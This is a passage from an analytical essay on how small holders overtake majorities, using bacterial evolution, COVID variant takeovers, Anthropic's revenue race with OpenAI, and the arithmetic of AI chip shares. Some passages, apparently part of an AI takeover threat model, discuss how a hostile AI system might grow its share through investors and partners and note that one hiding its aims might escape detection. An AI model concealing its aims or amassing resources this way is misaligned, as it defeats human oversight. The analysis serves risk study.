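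The researchers also freeze samples every 500 generations so that they can later revive them and test bacteria directly against their ancestors. The two competitors carry different versions of a harmless genetic marker, which makes one form red colonies on a special plate and the other white. The researchers mix the two, count the colonies of each colour at the start and the end, and calculate how much each type grew, allowing for the daily dilution. They report the result as relative fitness, which is the same as the proportional advantage p.

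Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, report more than 1,100 of these competitions. They used nine of the twelve populations, because the other three no longer formed colonies that could be counted reliably or had evolved the ability to eat citrate, another ingredient of the liquid. Average fitness rose by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The formula that best fits the experiment's earlier data puts fitness relative to the original ancestor, after t generations, at

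w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

This formula gives a fitness of about 1.66 after 40,000 generations and 1.72 after 60,000. The curve has no upper limit, but it flattens, and about half of the gain over those 60,000 generations comes in the first 5,000. The formula predicted a gain of 3.9% over the last 20,000 generations, somewhat less than the bacteria's actual gain. A competing formula, in which fitness approaches a ceiling of 1.70, predicted only 1.3%.

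Consider a mutant that is 10% fitter than the bacteria around it and makes up 0.1% of the population. While the others multiply by 100 in a day, the mutant multiplies by 100^1.1, or about 158. The ratio of mutants to the rest therefore rises each day by a factor of

100^0.1 = 1.58

The mutant reaches half of the population in about 15 days, during which the others double about 100 times. Starting from 1%, it needs 10 days and 66 doublings. (These figures treat the others' daily growth as constant. It falls a little once the mutant is common and uses up much of the glucose, but the delay is only a fraction of a day.)

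Smaller advantages take much longer. A mutant that is 1% fitter needs 150 days, or about 1,000 doublings, to grow from 0.1% of the population to half. Bacteria from generation 60,000 would do so in about two days against the original ancestor. Lenski and colleagues therefore used a 40,000-generation strain as the opponent in their competitions. It was close enough in fitness to the bacteria being tested for a competition to run for three days, which made small differences easier to measure.

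A hundred doublings multiply a population by about 10^30. If the researchers kept all the bacteria and gave them enough fresh liquid to keep growing at this rate, the culture would fill about 90 times the volume of the Earth after 15 days. The experiment can continue only because the researchers discard 99% of the bacteria every day. Apart from chance, this removes the same fraction of both types, so it makes room for more growth without changing their ratio. An economy that keeps what it builds has no equivalent to this daily removal, and can double only a limited number of times.

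Part of a mutant's advantage may not depend on the number of doublings. Bacteria take some time to start growing again after each transfer. A mutant that starts sooner gets a head start once a day, while one that divides faster gains with every doubling. In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) separate these effects by comparing a mutant's gain per doubling of the original strain with its gain per daily cycle.

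The choice matters if the dilution changes. With a thousandfold dilution, the bacteria would double about ten times a day, and a mutant that divides 10% faster would double its ratio to the others daily. It would reach half the population in ten days instead of 15, though still after 100 doublings of the others. A mutant whose only benefit is an earlier start would gain no more per day than before. *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution* describes an experiment with both dilutions, in which each population began with two marked lineages. In most of the populations that the researchers diluted a thousandfold, one lineage had completely replaced the other by day 90.

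When Fink and Manhart recalculated fitness in Lenski's experiment, both measures showed the same long-term rise. But the twelve populations ranked differently under the two measures at almost every point in time, and the fittest population overall was different too.

### Why most faster-growing mutants disappear

A new mutation starts in a single cell, far less than 0.1% of the population. Most beneficial mutations die out by chance while only a few cells carry them.

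Suppose that each mutant cell leaves an average of 1 + s descendants in the next generation, where s is its advantage, while the rest of the population only replaces itself. The number varies randomly from cell to cell, and some cells leave none. Let P be the probability that the mutant's line survives permanently. The line dies out only if none of the descendants starts a surviving line. For the usual (Poisson) type of random variation, this means

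1 − P = e^(−(1 + s)P)

When a mutant's advantage s is small, its chance of survival is close to 2s, a rule that the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane described in the 1920s. A mutant with a 1% advantage therefore has about a 98% chance of dying out. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a more general version, in which 2s is divided by the variance of the number of offspring. The more the number of offspring varies between cells, the lower the mutant's chance of survival.

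*Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* reports a simulation of the process. The program placed one mutant in a population of 250,000 and followed it until it took over or disappeared, repeating this 200,000 times for each size of advantage. The mutant's success rate matched 2s for small advantages and fell below it for larger ones. For a 10% advantage, the equation above gives 17.6%, while 2s gives 20%.

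The rule needs adjusting for a population that grows and shrinks every day. *Mutant fate in spatially structured populations on graphs* gives a formula for repeated growth and dilution. If the researchers transfer a large number of cells and n of them are mutants, the chance that the mutants eventually take over is about

1 − e^(−2nd)

where d is the daily rise in the logarithm of the ratio. For the mutant with a 10% advantage, d is 0.46. One such cell in the transferred sample has about a 60% chance, and ten have a chance above 99.9%, though the formula is less accurate for advantages this large.

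But few new mutants survive the transfer. About half of the cell divisions in a day happen during the last doubling, so a typical new mutant exists as only one or two cells when the researchers discard 99% of the flask. A rough calculation that accounts for this gives a new mutant with a 10% advantage only a 2% or 3% chance of taking over, even if no better mutant appears.

The risk that a type dies out by chance depends on its number of copies, not its share. In a sample of a million cells, a type with 0.1% has a thousand copies, and if it is 10% fitter, the probability that all of their lines die out is negligible. Chance extinction therefore doesn't undermine the earlier calculation from 0.1% to half. But biologists can measure a takeover only if the mutant survives long enough for them to notice it, so a record of successful takeovers is weak evidence of how often a faster-growing type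 succeeds from the beginning.

### Rivals that arise during a takeover

A mutant that escapes early extinction can still lose to a better mutant that arises while the first is still spreading. Biologists call this clonal interference. Lenski's bacteria reproduce asexually, so the majority cannot copy the mutant's successful change the way people do in the strategy-stealing argument. It can improve only through its own mutations.

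Suppose that a mutant with a 10% advantage over the original type makes up 0.1% of the population, and that a second mutant, a hundred times rarer, has a 20% advantage over the original type. For the first week and a half, the first mutant seems to be taking over. Its share peaks at about 14% after 12 or 13 days, when the second mutant is about as common as the original type. The second mutant passes half of the population on day 13, and by day 20 the first is back to about 1%. Someone who measured the first mutant's advantage over the original type on day 5, and assumed it would last, would have predicted that this mutant would reach half of the population on day 15.

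*Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing* tracks mutations in three laboratory evolution experiments by sequencing whole populations. Of the mutations common enough to detect, 74 (63%) later became rarer, and 42 of those had disappeared by the end. Of the mutations that reached more than 10% of a population, 91% occurred with at least one other mutation in the same cells, so it can be hard to tell which mutation caused the growth advantage.

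*Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* reports prominent clonal interference in nine of the twelve populations in Lenski's experiment. In some of them, competing groups of lineages coexisted for more than 10,000 generations while new mutations continued to spread within each group. Clonal interference can't easily explain such long coexistence, since the faster-growing group should have won much sooner. In at least one population, the groups coexist because each does better when it is rare. A group's advantage shrinks as its share grows, and the ratio settles where neither gains on the other. In such a case, a growth advantage measured at 0.1% may disappear well before the small holder's share nears half.

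A slow takeover leaves more time for a better rival to appear and interfere. A mutant with a 1% advantage takes ten times as long to reach half the population as one with a 10% advantage. Advantages also tend to shrink as the experiment continues, because a beneficial mutation usually helps less in bacteria that are already very fit, as Lenski and colleagues explain. Populations that evolved higher mutation rates gained fitness faster.

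### Alpha and Omicron

Coronavirus variants compete for people to infect, and testing during the pandemic recorded their shares in many countries. Epidemiologists measure a variant's growth advantage as the daily rise in the logarithm of the ratio of its infections to its rivals'. An advantage of 0.1 a day means the ratio doubles about once a week.

Researchers can identify variants by sequencing samples. For Alpha and Omicron, they could also estimate the variant's share quickly from some standard tests. When a stretch of one of the virus's genes was missing, these tests could not detect that gene but still detected others, so researchers counted the samples with this result.

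Alpha spread across England in late 2020. In *Estimated transmissibility and impact of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 in England*, Davies, Abbott and colleagues (2021) analysed more than 150,000 sequenced samples from the UK. In the first 31 days after its discovery, Alpha's share grew faster than that of any of the 307 other lineages with enough data. The researchers estimated its growth advantage over the previously dominant lineage at 0.104 a day. Delta later displaced Alpha and other major variants in most of the world, and then Omicron displaced Delta. In *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa*, Viana, Moyo and colleagues (2022) estimated Omicron's growth advantage over Delta at 0.24 a day in South Africa's Gauteng province.

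The number of days from a share s to half is ln((1 − s)/s) divided by the daily advantage.

| Variant and place | Advantage per day | Days from 0.1% to half | Days from 1% to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, Denmark | 0.080 | 86 | 57 |
| Alpha, United States | 0.084 | 82 | 55 |
| Alpha, Switzerland | 0.101 | 68 | 45 |
| Alpha, United Kingdom | 0.104 | 66 | 44 |
| Omicron over Delta, Gauteng | 0.24 | 29 | 19 |

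For the UK, "half" means that the new variant is as common as the previously dominant lineage, not that it accounts for half of all infections. The estimate for Omicron is less certain than the others. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.33, which means growing from 0.1% to half would take between 43 and 21 days.

These times are broadly consistent with the observed replacements. Scientists first detected Alpha in the UK in September 2020, and by 29 March 2021 it caused about 95% of new infections in England. At 0.104 a day, the rise from 0.1% to 95% takes 95 days, well under the six months between those dates. This is a weak test, though, because nobody knows Alpha's share when it first appeared, and it may have reached 95% well before the end of March.

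Danish data allow a closer check. According to *Introduction and transmission of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7, Alpha variant, in Denmark*, the first Danish case of Alpha was in a sample taken on 14 November 2020. *Increased transmissibility of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 by age and viral load* covers 5,241 Danish households with an infected person between 11 January and 7 February 2021. In 808 of them, or 15%, that person had Alpha. If Alpha also made up 15% of all infections in the middle of that period, an advantage of 0.080 a day implies a share of about 0.06% on 14 November and half in mid-February. Both are plausible, and Alpha did become dominant in early 2021, according to the household study.

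Viana and colleagues estimated from differences between virus genomes that the last common ancestor of their Omicron samples existed around 9 October 2021. By the week beginning 21 November, about 90% of the relevant positive tests in South Africa showed Omicron's marker. With an advantage of 0.24 a day, Omicron would have needed a starting share of about one in 7,000 to reach that level in those six and a half weeks. That is reasonable for a variant that began with very few infections, when South Africa was reporting only 100 to 200 cases a day. This check is rough because it applies Gauteng's growth advantage to the whole country.

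A variant's share could also rise because it happened to start in places where people meet more often, even if it is no better at spreading than its rivals. Davies and colleagues checked for this using phone-based mobility data and surveys of social contact, and found no substantial difference between areas with a lot of Alpha and areas with little.

### Gaining share while infections fall

A variant can take over even while its infections are falling, if its rivals' infections fall faster. Suppose older variants cause 10,000 infections a day and Alpha causes 100. Strict restrictions then make the older variants shrink at a continuous rate of 0.12 a day. Alpha has an advantage of 0.104 a day, so it shrinks at only 0.016 a day. After 44 days, each causes about 50 infections a day. Total infections have fallen by 99%, and Alpha's share has risen from 1% to half.

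Omicron seems to have begun spreading in Gauteng while total cases were still falling. *The Spread of SARS-CoV-2 Variant Omicron* shows that weekly cases there fell from July to October 2021, as the Delta wave ended. If the genetic estimate of Omicron's origin is right, Omicron was already spreading in October, and its share was rising while it was still too rare to affect the total. The evidence is indirect, since the earliest known South African sample of Omicron's main form dates from 8 November.

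A minority can overtake a majority that is barely growing. In one analysis, Davies and colleagues estimated that infections with older variants in England grew at a rate of only 0.007 a day and that Alpha's growth rate was 0.067 a day higher. At those rates, Alpha would take 103 days to rise from 0.1% of infections to half, while infections with the older variants would double only once. In Lenski's flasks, the majority would double 100 times while a mutant with a 10% advantage made the same rise.

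Whether a takeover can continue during a decline depends on where the advantage comes from. If each infection causes R new ones after T days, infections grow at a continuous rate of

ln(R) / T

A variant that spreads more easily has a higher reproduction number, R. Davies and colleagues assumed a generation time, T, of 5.5 days and calculated that Alpha's R was 77% higher than its rival's. Alpha's growth rate is therefore higher by ln(1.77)/5.5, or 0.104 a day, whether the epidemic is growing or shrinking, so this is a fixed-gap advantage.

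A variant could also grow faster because each infection leads to the next one sooner, which makes T smaller. This proportional advantage helps only while infections are rising. Suppose T is 4 days for the new variant and 5.5 for the old one. If R is 1.5 for both, the new variant gains 0.028 a day on the old one. If restrictions cut R to 0.8 for both, the new variant loses 0.015 a day, because its infections die out sooner. A small holder with a proportional advantage can therefore overtake a larger one only while both are growing, and it falls further behind when both are shrinking.

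Davies and colleagues used this difference to test why Alpha was spreading. They fitted several versions of an epidemic model, each with a different explanation, to data on deaths, hospital admissions and test results. The version with a shorter T predicted that Alpha's share would drop under England's strict restrictions in late December 2020, and fitted the data poorly. The version in which Alpha spread more easily per contact performed best, although Davies and colleagues caution that several causes could have acted together.

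A minority's share can grow whether the majority's absolute numbers rise, fall or stay the same. When Omicron reached England in November 2021, public health officials urgently needed to know whether Omicron infections would add to Delta infections or replace them, according to *The rapid replacement of the Delta variant by Omicron (B.1.1.529) in England*. A growth advantage over Delta was compatible with either outcome.

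### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of Alpha's advantage varied even within England, from 0.067 to 0.118 a day, because researchers used different methods. The lowest comes from comparing how fast the epidemic grew in local areas with different shares of Alpha, using a flexible curve for each region to account for other changes over time. Without these curves, the estimate rises to 0.085. The curves reduce the risk of attributing growth to Alpha that had another cause, but they may also remove some of the growth that Alpha did cause. Alpha would go from a 0.1% share to half in 59 days at the highest estimate, compared with 103 days at the lowest.

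Studies also estimated that Alpha spread 29% to 130% more easily than other lineages. The early Danish estimates, at 36% to 55%, were in the lower part of that range. Results may differ between countries partly because the studies compared Alpha with different lineages. The UK figure of 0.104 compares Alpha with one previously dominant lineage, while the Danish figure compares it with all other lineages combined. The Danish household study avoids some of these problems by looking at people who live together. When the first infected person had Alpha, 38% of other household members caught the virus, compared with 27% for other lineages.

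Alpha's growth relative to other lineages declined slightly over time. Davies and colleagues warn that the latest part of the decline is uncertain because laboratories had not yet added all the recent samples to the database. Viana and colleagues say their early estimate for Omicron could be too high, because laboratories had deliberately sequenced samples that showed its marker and because a few large outbreaks can distort the data when cases are low. Their estimates also varied by place, with Omicron doubling every 5.1 days across southern Africa and every 2.8 days in Gauteng.

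Immunity probably explains much of Omicron's advantage over Delta. If 80% of people are immune to Delta and half of them can still catch Omicron, Delta can infect 20% of the population and Omicron 60%, so Omicron's R is three times as high even if it is no more infectious. If only 40% are immune to Delta, evading that immunity completely would make Omicron's R only 1.67 times as high. *Attenuated fusogenicity and pathogenicity of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant* puts Omicron's R in South Africa at 3.3 times Delta's. Because surveys suggested that more than 60% of people there had some protection against Delta, Viana and colleagues conclude that evading immunity was a major cause of Omicron's spread in the country.

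Omicron's advantage over Delta therefore depended on the population's existing immunity. Earlier waves had left Delta with fewer people to infect, but many of the people protected against Delta could still catch Omicron. Omicron would have had a smaller advantage in a population with little immunity, so its advantage in Gauteng in November 2021 was not a reliable guide to its advantage elsewhere or later.

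## Anthropic's revenue against OpenAI's, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, overtook OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, in sales unusually quickly. Anthropic's sales ran at about 4% of OpenAI's at the end of 2023 and were larger by April 2026. Unlike bacteria and viruses, companies can study a rival's plans, cut their prices and raise money from investors. Anthropic is treated here as the small holder, and OpenAI as the majority, only because Anthropic started smaller.

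### The revenue record

Most published revenue figures for the two companies are run rates, which scale recent sales up to a full year. According to a Reuters columnist quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies a month of subscriptions by 12, and adds the two. A run rate reflects new growth quickly, but in a fast-growing company it is well above the past year's revenue. Anthropic ended 2025 at a run rate of about $9 billion, although its revenue for the year was $4.6 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $41 million in 2023.

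Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives Anthropic's revenue run rate as $87 million in January 2024 and $1 billion that December. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI at the start of each year, so OpenAI's is that total minus Anthropic's.

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its run-rate revenue had passed $30 billion a year, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*. OpenAI had said a week earlier that it was taking in $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year, so Anthropic was now ahead, as Peers pointed out in *Anthropic’s Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued*. The latest Anthropic figure, $81 billion as of October 31, 2026, comes from its filing with the US securities regulator, summarised in EconoTimes'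 *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). For OpenAI, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal article that relies on unnamed sources, gives about $50 billion at the end of both September and November. The table assumes the same for October.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Ratio | Reported by |
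|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $0.087 billion | $2.0 billion | 0.04 | Futurum Group; You and Bye |
| End of 2024 | $1 billion | $5.5 billion | 0.18 | Futurum Group; You and Bye |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | $21 billion | 0.43 | You and Bye |
| Early April 2026 | $30 billion | $24 billion | 1.25 | Anthropic, in Asianet Newsable; OpenAI, in Peers |
| End of July 2026 (OpenAI: August) | $65 billion | $40 billion | 1.6 | You and Bye |
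| End of October 2026 | $81 billion | $50 billion | 1.6 | Anthropic, in EconoTimes; unnamed sources, in Hindustan Times |

Several of these figures, such as "over $40 billion", are lower bounds, and the dates for the two companies don't match exactly, so small changes in the ratio mean little.

Anthropic's run rate had to double 4.5 times relative to OpenAI's to catch up. This took a little over two years. The ratio of Anthropic's run rate to OpenAI's grew about 4.4-fold a year on average, but the pace varied greatly. In the next table, p is the number of times Anthropic's run rate doubled for each doubling of OpenAI's.

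| Period | Ratio multiplied by | Relative doublings | Yearly advantage | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 2025 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| January to early April 2026 | 2.9 | 1.5 | about 60 | about 9 |
| Early April to end of July 2026 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| August to October 2026 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The yearly advantage would be the same in every row if the advantage were fixed-gap, and p would be the same in every row if it were proportional. Neither assumption comes close to fitting the data. Anthropic made more progress relative to OpenAI in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2025, and then made none from August to October.

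You and Bye suggest that coding agents caused the burst. These AI programs, which write and edit software with little supervision, may have become good enough for wide use around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model in late 2025. OpenAI had a similar burst when ChatGPT appeared. Its revenue grew more than tenfold to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to about threefold in 2024. On this view, the early 2026 figure of 60 is the effect of one successful product and shouldn't be treated as a growth rate that might last.

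The later slowdown also shows up in revenue the companies actually earned. Anthropic's rose by about 47% in the third quarter of 2026, from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. It had grown by more than 140% in the second quarter. OpenAI's rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, which attributes OpenAI's recovery to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and more work on agents. Anthropic's revenue was therefore about 1.7 times OpenAI's in both quarters.

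This resembles the earlier case in which the majority copies a small holder's new method after a delay, and the ratio stops rising but doesn't fall. Three months is too short to be confident that the ratio will stay level. Although it was level over August to October as a whole, it moved somewhat within that period, because OpenAI did most of its growing before the end of September, while *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) describes a surge in Anthropic's run rate during October. OpenAI's sales then stalled after a new model, GPT-6.2, was poorly received.

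### Forecasts of the crossing

Early in 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI forecast when Anthropic's revenue would overtake OpenAI's. It fitted a constant growth rate to each company's annualised revenue since that figure first reached $1 billion. Anthropic's was multiplying by 10 each year and OpenAI's by 3.4, so the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's was multiplying by 2.9 each year. At those rates, the two companies would draw level in August 2026, at about $43 billion a year each, with a 90% interval for the date of February 2026 to April 2027.

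Anthropic overtook OpenAI about five months before that central date. Its run rate had reached $19 billion by early March (Small, 2026, *Anthropic More Than Doubled Its Revenue to Nearly $20 Billion*), and it passed $30 billion by early April. If OpenAI's run rate was $24 billion in the second half of March, Anthropic passed it then. That date is within Epoch AI's interval, near its early end, and the revenue at the crossing was little more than half the forecast.

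Anthropic overtook OpenAI earlier than their trends implied because Anthropic grew faster than its trend and OpenAI grew more slowly. Had both kept growing at the fitted rates after the end of 2025, Anthropic would have reached about $16 billion by early April and OpenAI about $29 billion. Anthropic actually reached $30 billion and OpenAI $24 billion.

Epoch AI had thought its forecast was more likely to be too early than too late. Its post about the forecast called extrapolation "an aggressive way to forecast revenues", since such high growth rates often fall as companies get larger. Epoch AI had also found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had already slowed to 7 times a year since July 2025, which would have moved the crossing to December 2026. The companies' own plans implied a later date. Investors had heard that OpenAI was budgeting for growth of about 2.2 times in 2026 and Anthropic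 for 4 times or less. At those rates, Anthropic, which began the year with 0.43 times OpenAI's revenue, would catch up no earlier than mid-2027. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a better forecast in December 2025. According to Fortune (2026), he thought it perhaps most likely that Anthropic's revenue would be ahead within a year.

Applying 2024's yearly advantage of 4.2 from the start of 2025 is a cruder method, but it would have come closer than any of these, predicting a crossing in March 2026. Updating at the end of 2025 with that year's advantage of 2.4 would have moved the prediction to the end of December 2026, nine months too late. The older figure was more accurate by luck, because the low advantage in 2025 and the very high one in the first quarter of 2026 happened to average out to about the 2024 level.

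Extrapolating from the burst would have given a far worse forecast. If the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's had kept growing as it did from January to early April, it would have reached 13 by the end of October, and Anthropic would have had 93% of the two companies' combined revenue instead of the 62% it actually had.

Later forecasts were too low for Anthropic and too high for OpenAI. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports that in October, investors cut their year-end forecasts for Anthropic to about $74 billion, which appears to refer to its run rate. Anthropic passed that figure before the month ended. OpenAI finished November nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter.

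### OpenAI's reported jump in September

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 29 September that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion, up from just over $40 billion in August. Anthropic's latest published figure was still $65 billion, so OpenAI seemed to have retaken the lead, with a ratio of Anthropic's run rate to OpenAI's of 0.93. OpenAI would then have gained 0.8 relative doublings in about two months.

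Of the apparent $30 billion increase in OpenAI's revenue since August, $20 billion came from a change in accounting method. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected the $70 billion figure to $50 billion nine days after it was reported. The higher figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted a direct comparison. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and counts the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales.

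The ratio of Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's depends on whether both figures include their partners' cuts. According to a source in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), Anthropic's revenue would be 6% to 10% lower without those cuts, which makes the October ratio about 1.5. If both companies count full sales, Anthropic's $81 billion against OpenAI's $70 billion gives a ratio of only 1.16. Both corrections can be right only if partners keep about 29% of OpenAI's full sales but at most 10% of Anthropic's. That is possible if their contracts differ a lot, but neither company has published enough detail to check. Revenue without the partners' cuts is the better measure for a growth race, since a company can't reinvest money that its partners keep.

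The choice also affects when Anthropic passed OpenAI. Excluding the partners' cuts, Anthropic's run rate was $27 billion or $28 billion in early April, still ahead of OpenAI's. If full sales are counted, OpenAI's run rate was about $34 billion and higher than Anthropic's, assuming that OpenAI's figure was too low by the same proportion in April as in September. Anthropic would then have passed it a month or two later, as its run rate reached $47 billion in May.

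### Growth that investors paid for

From 2023 to 2025, Anthropic had about $5 billion in revenue and $11.6 billion in operating losses, including a $1.5 billion legal settlement. Its revenue covered only 30% of its operating costs. Investors supplied $30 billion in February 2026, $65 billion in May and $81 billion when the company listed its shares in November. The total is more than five times the $33.2 billion in revenue it earned in the first nine months of the year.

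Anthropic has started to rely less on outside money. Its operations produced more cash than they used for the first time in the first half of 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). OpenAI still depends much more on outside money. It had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

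Growth in this race came largely from new capital, which Hoagy distinguished from growth through returns in the hedge-fund example. An AI system with a tiny share could overtake others this way only if investors chose to back it, and it would also need customers and suppliers. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its competitors, and about a quarter comes from five customers. If partners recognised that an AI system was hostile, it could lose this kind of growth very quickly, although a system that hid its aims might not.

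Revenue is also a flow of income, while most of the earlier examples compared stocks of money or capital. The two companies' holdings were roughly level when Anthropic's revenue was far ahead. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, and OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. Anthropic passed OpenAI in market value in late May, about two months after passing it in revenue, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion against OpenAI's $852 billion.

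### A start nearer to 0.1%

Anthropic started with 4% of the two companies' combined revenue. At Anthropic's average advantage up to April 2026, a company that started with 0.1% would have needed 4.6 years to draw level, instead of a little over two. At Anthropic's 2025 advantage, it would have needed eight years. The comparison also has a selection problem like the one with beneficial mutations, since this pair of companies is interesting partly because the smaller one overtook the larger. You and Bye note that every other specialist developer of AI models, including France's Mistral and the Chinese companies, still had a revenue run rate below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026.

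The AI industry as a whole does start from about 0.1% of the world economy. You and Bye cite an estimate that generative AI sales are approaching $200 billion a year. If sales tripled every year, they would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They call this calculation very naive and don't offer it as a forecast. Sales also aren't directly comparable with world output, which excludes what businesses buy from each other and use up in production. Anthropic, for example, spent more than half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 on computing.

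If AI sales tripled every year and the rest of the world economy grew 3% a year, AI sales would equal the rest of the economy in about six and a half years. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined run rate grew from $105 billion to about $131 billion between August and the end of October, a pace that would multiply it by about 2.4 in a year. At that pace, catching up would take eight years.

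## Holding 0.1% of the world's AI chips

Anthropic and OpenAI spend much of their money on computing power, most of which they rent from the companies that own the chips. Chip supply limits growth in a way that revenue does not, because buyers together can't get more chips than the factories make. To increase its share of the world's AI chips, a small holder therefore has to get a larger share of new chips than it has of existing ones.

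### The stock of chips and its owners

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database draws on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e). The H100 is the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI converts other chips by dividing their peak speed on 8-bit calculations by the H100's. Nvidia's newer B300 counts as about 2.5 H100e.

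According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running, assuming chips take three months to install. The stock had tripled during the year.

The world's AI computing power has grown a little more slowly since. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that it grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. The estimate compares all chips sold by the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold by the second quarter of 2026, according to a Russian-language article, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Epoch AI's sales figures add up to 12.6 million H100e by the end of June 2025, so at that growth rate the stock a year later was about 33 million.

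Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock will eventually grow at that rate too. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which supports a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that the stock would grow only 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027.

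Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter and the combined share of Chinese companies at just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

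The companies that use the chips often don't own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These five together used somewhat under 40% of the chips then running. The estimates for the labs inside Google and Meta are especially uncertain, because outsiders don't know how those companies divide their chips between AI research and other work.

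### What 0.1% amounts to

The table converts two shares of the mid-2026 stock into B300 chips, electricity and money.

| Share | Computing power | B300 chips | Electricity | Cost of chips | Cost of a whole data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33,000 H100e | 13,000 | 37 MW | $0.56 billion | $1.65 billion |
| 1% | 330,000 H100e | 131,000 | 370 MW | $5.6 billion | $16.5 billion |

A B300 costs $43,000 and draws up to 1,400 watts, according to Epoch AI's sales data. The electricity column doubles that wattage because a data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips. On this basis the whole stock draws about 37 gigawatts, which fits the "tens of gigawatts" in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The last column assumes a cost of $50,000 per H100e, the same as at Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which houses chips for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that site's cost at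 $35 billion for about 700,000 H100e. Cheaper chips, such as the ones Google designs for itself, would lower both costs.

An ordinary data centre holds 0.1% of the world's AI chips. About 1% is in Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI built in Memphis and now rents to Anthropic. Many companies could afford 0.1%, and perhaps a few dozen could afford 1%.

A holder's share also depends on what it uses the chips for. Li estimated how many requests the world's chips can serve at once when running AI agents. This capacity depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as on speed, and it grew 4.6-fold in the same year that computing power grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, provided about 73% of the capacity for running agents but only 50% of the computing power. A holder with 0.1% of the computing power would have about 0.15% of this capacity if all its chips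 were Blackwells, and about 0.05% if none were. These capacities are calculated, and in a test with one large model, a Blackwell system reached only about half of its calculated output.

### Growing just to keep the same share

If the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.6-fold in a year, a holder must grow its own 2.6-fold to keep its share. A holder with 33,000 H100e would need 86,000 a year later, which means buying about $900 million worth of B300s. If it bought nothing, its share would fall from 0.1% to 0.04% after one year and to 0.006% after three.

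Colossus 1's share of the world's AI computing power has shrunk even though Colossus 1 has grown. It had 100,000 H100e in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. That was about 2% of all the AI computing power sold up to then. It has since tripled to about 300,000 H100e, which is only 0.9% of the mid-2026 stock.

Reaching parity in three years takes far more. The holder's share has to rise 500-fold, from 0.1% to 50%, or 7.9-fold each year. Since the stock itself grows 2.6-fold, the holder must multiply its chips by about 21 every year. Starting from 1%, it must multiply them by 9.6. (The yearly advantage over the majority is still 10 for a start at 0.1%, as in the earlier table. The majority grows more slowly than the stock here, because each chip the small holder gets is one that the majority doesn't.)

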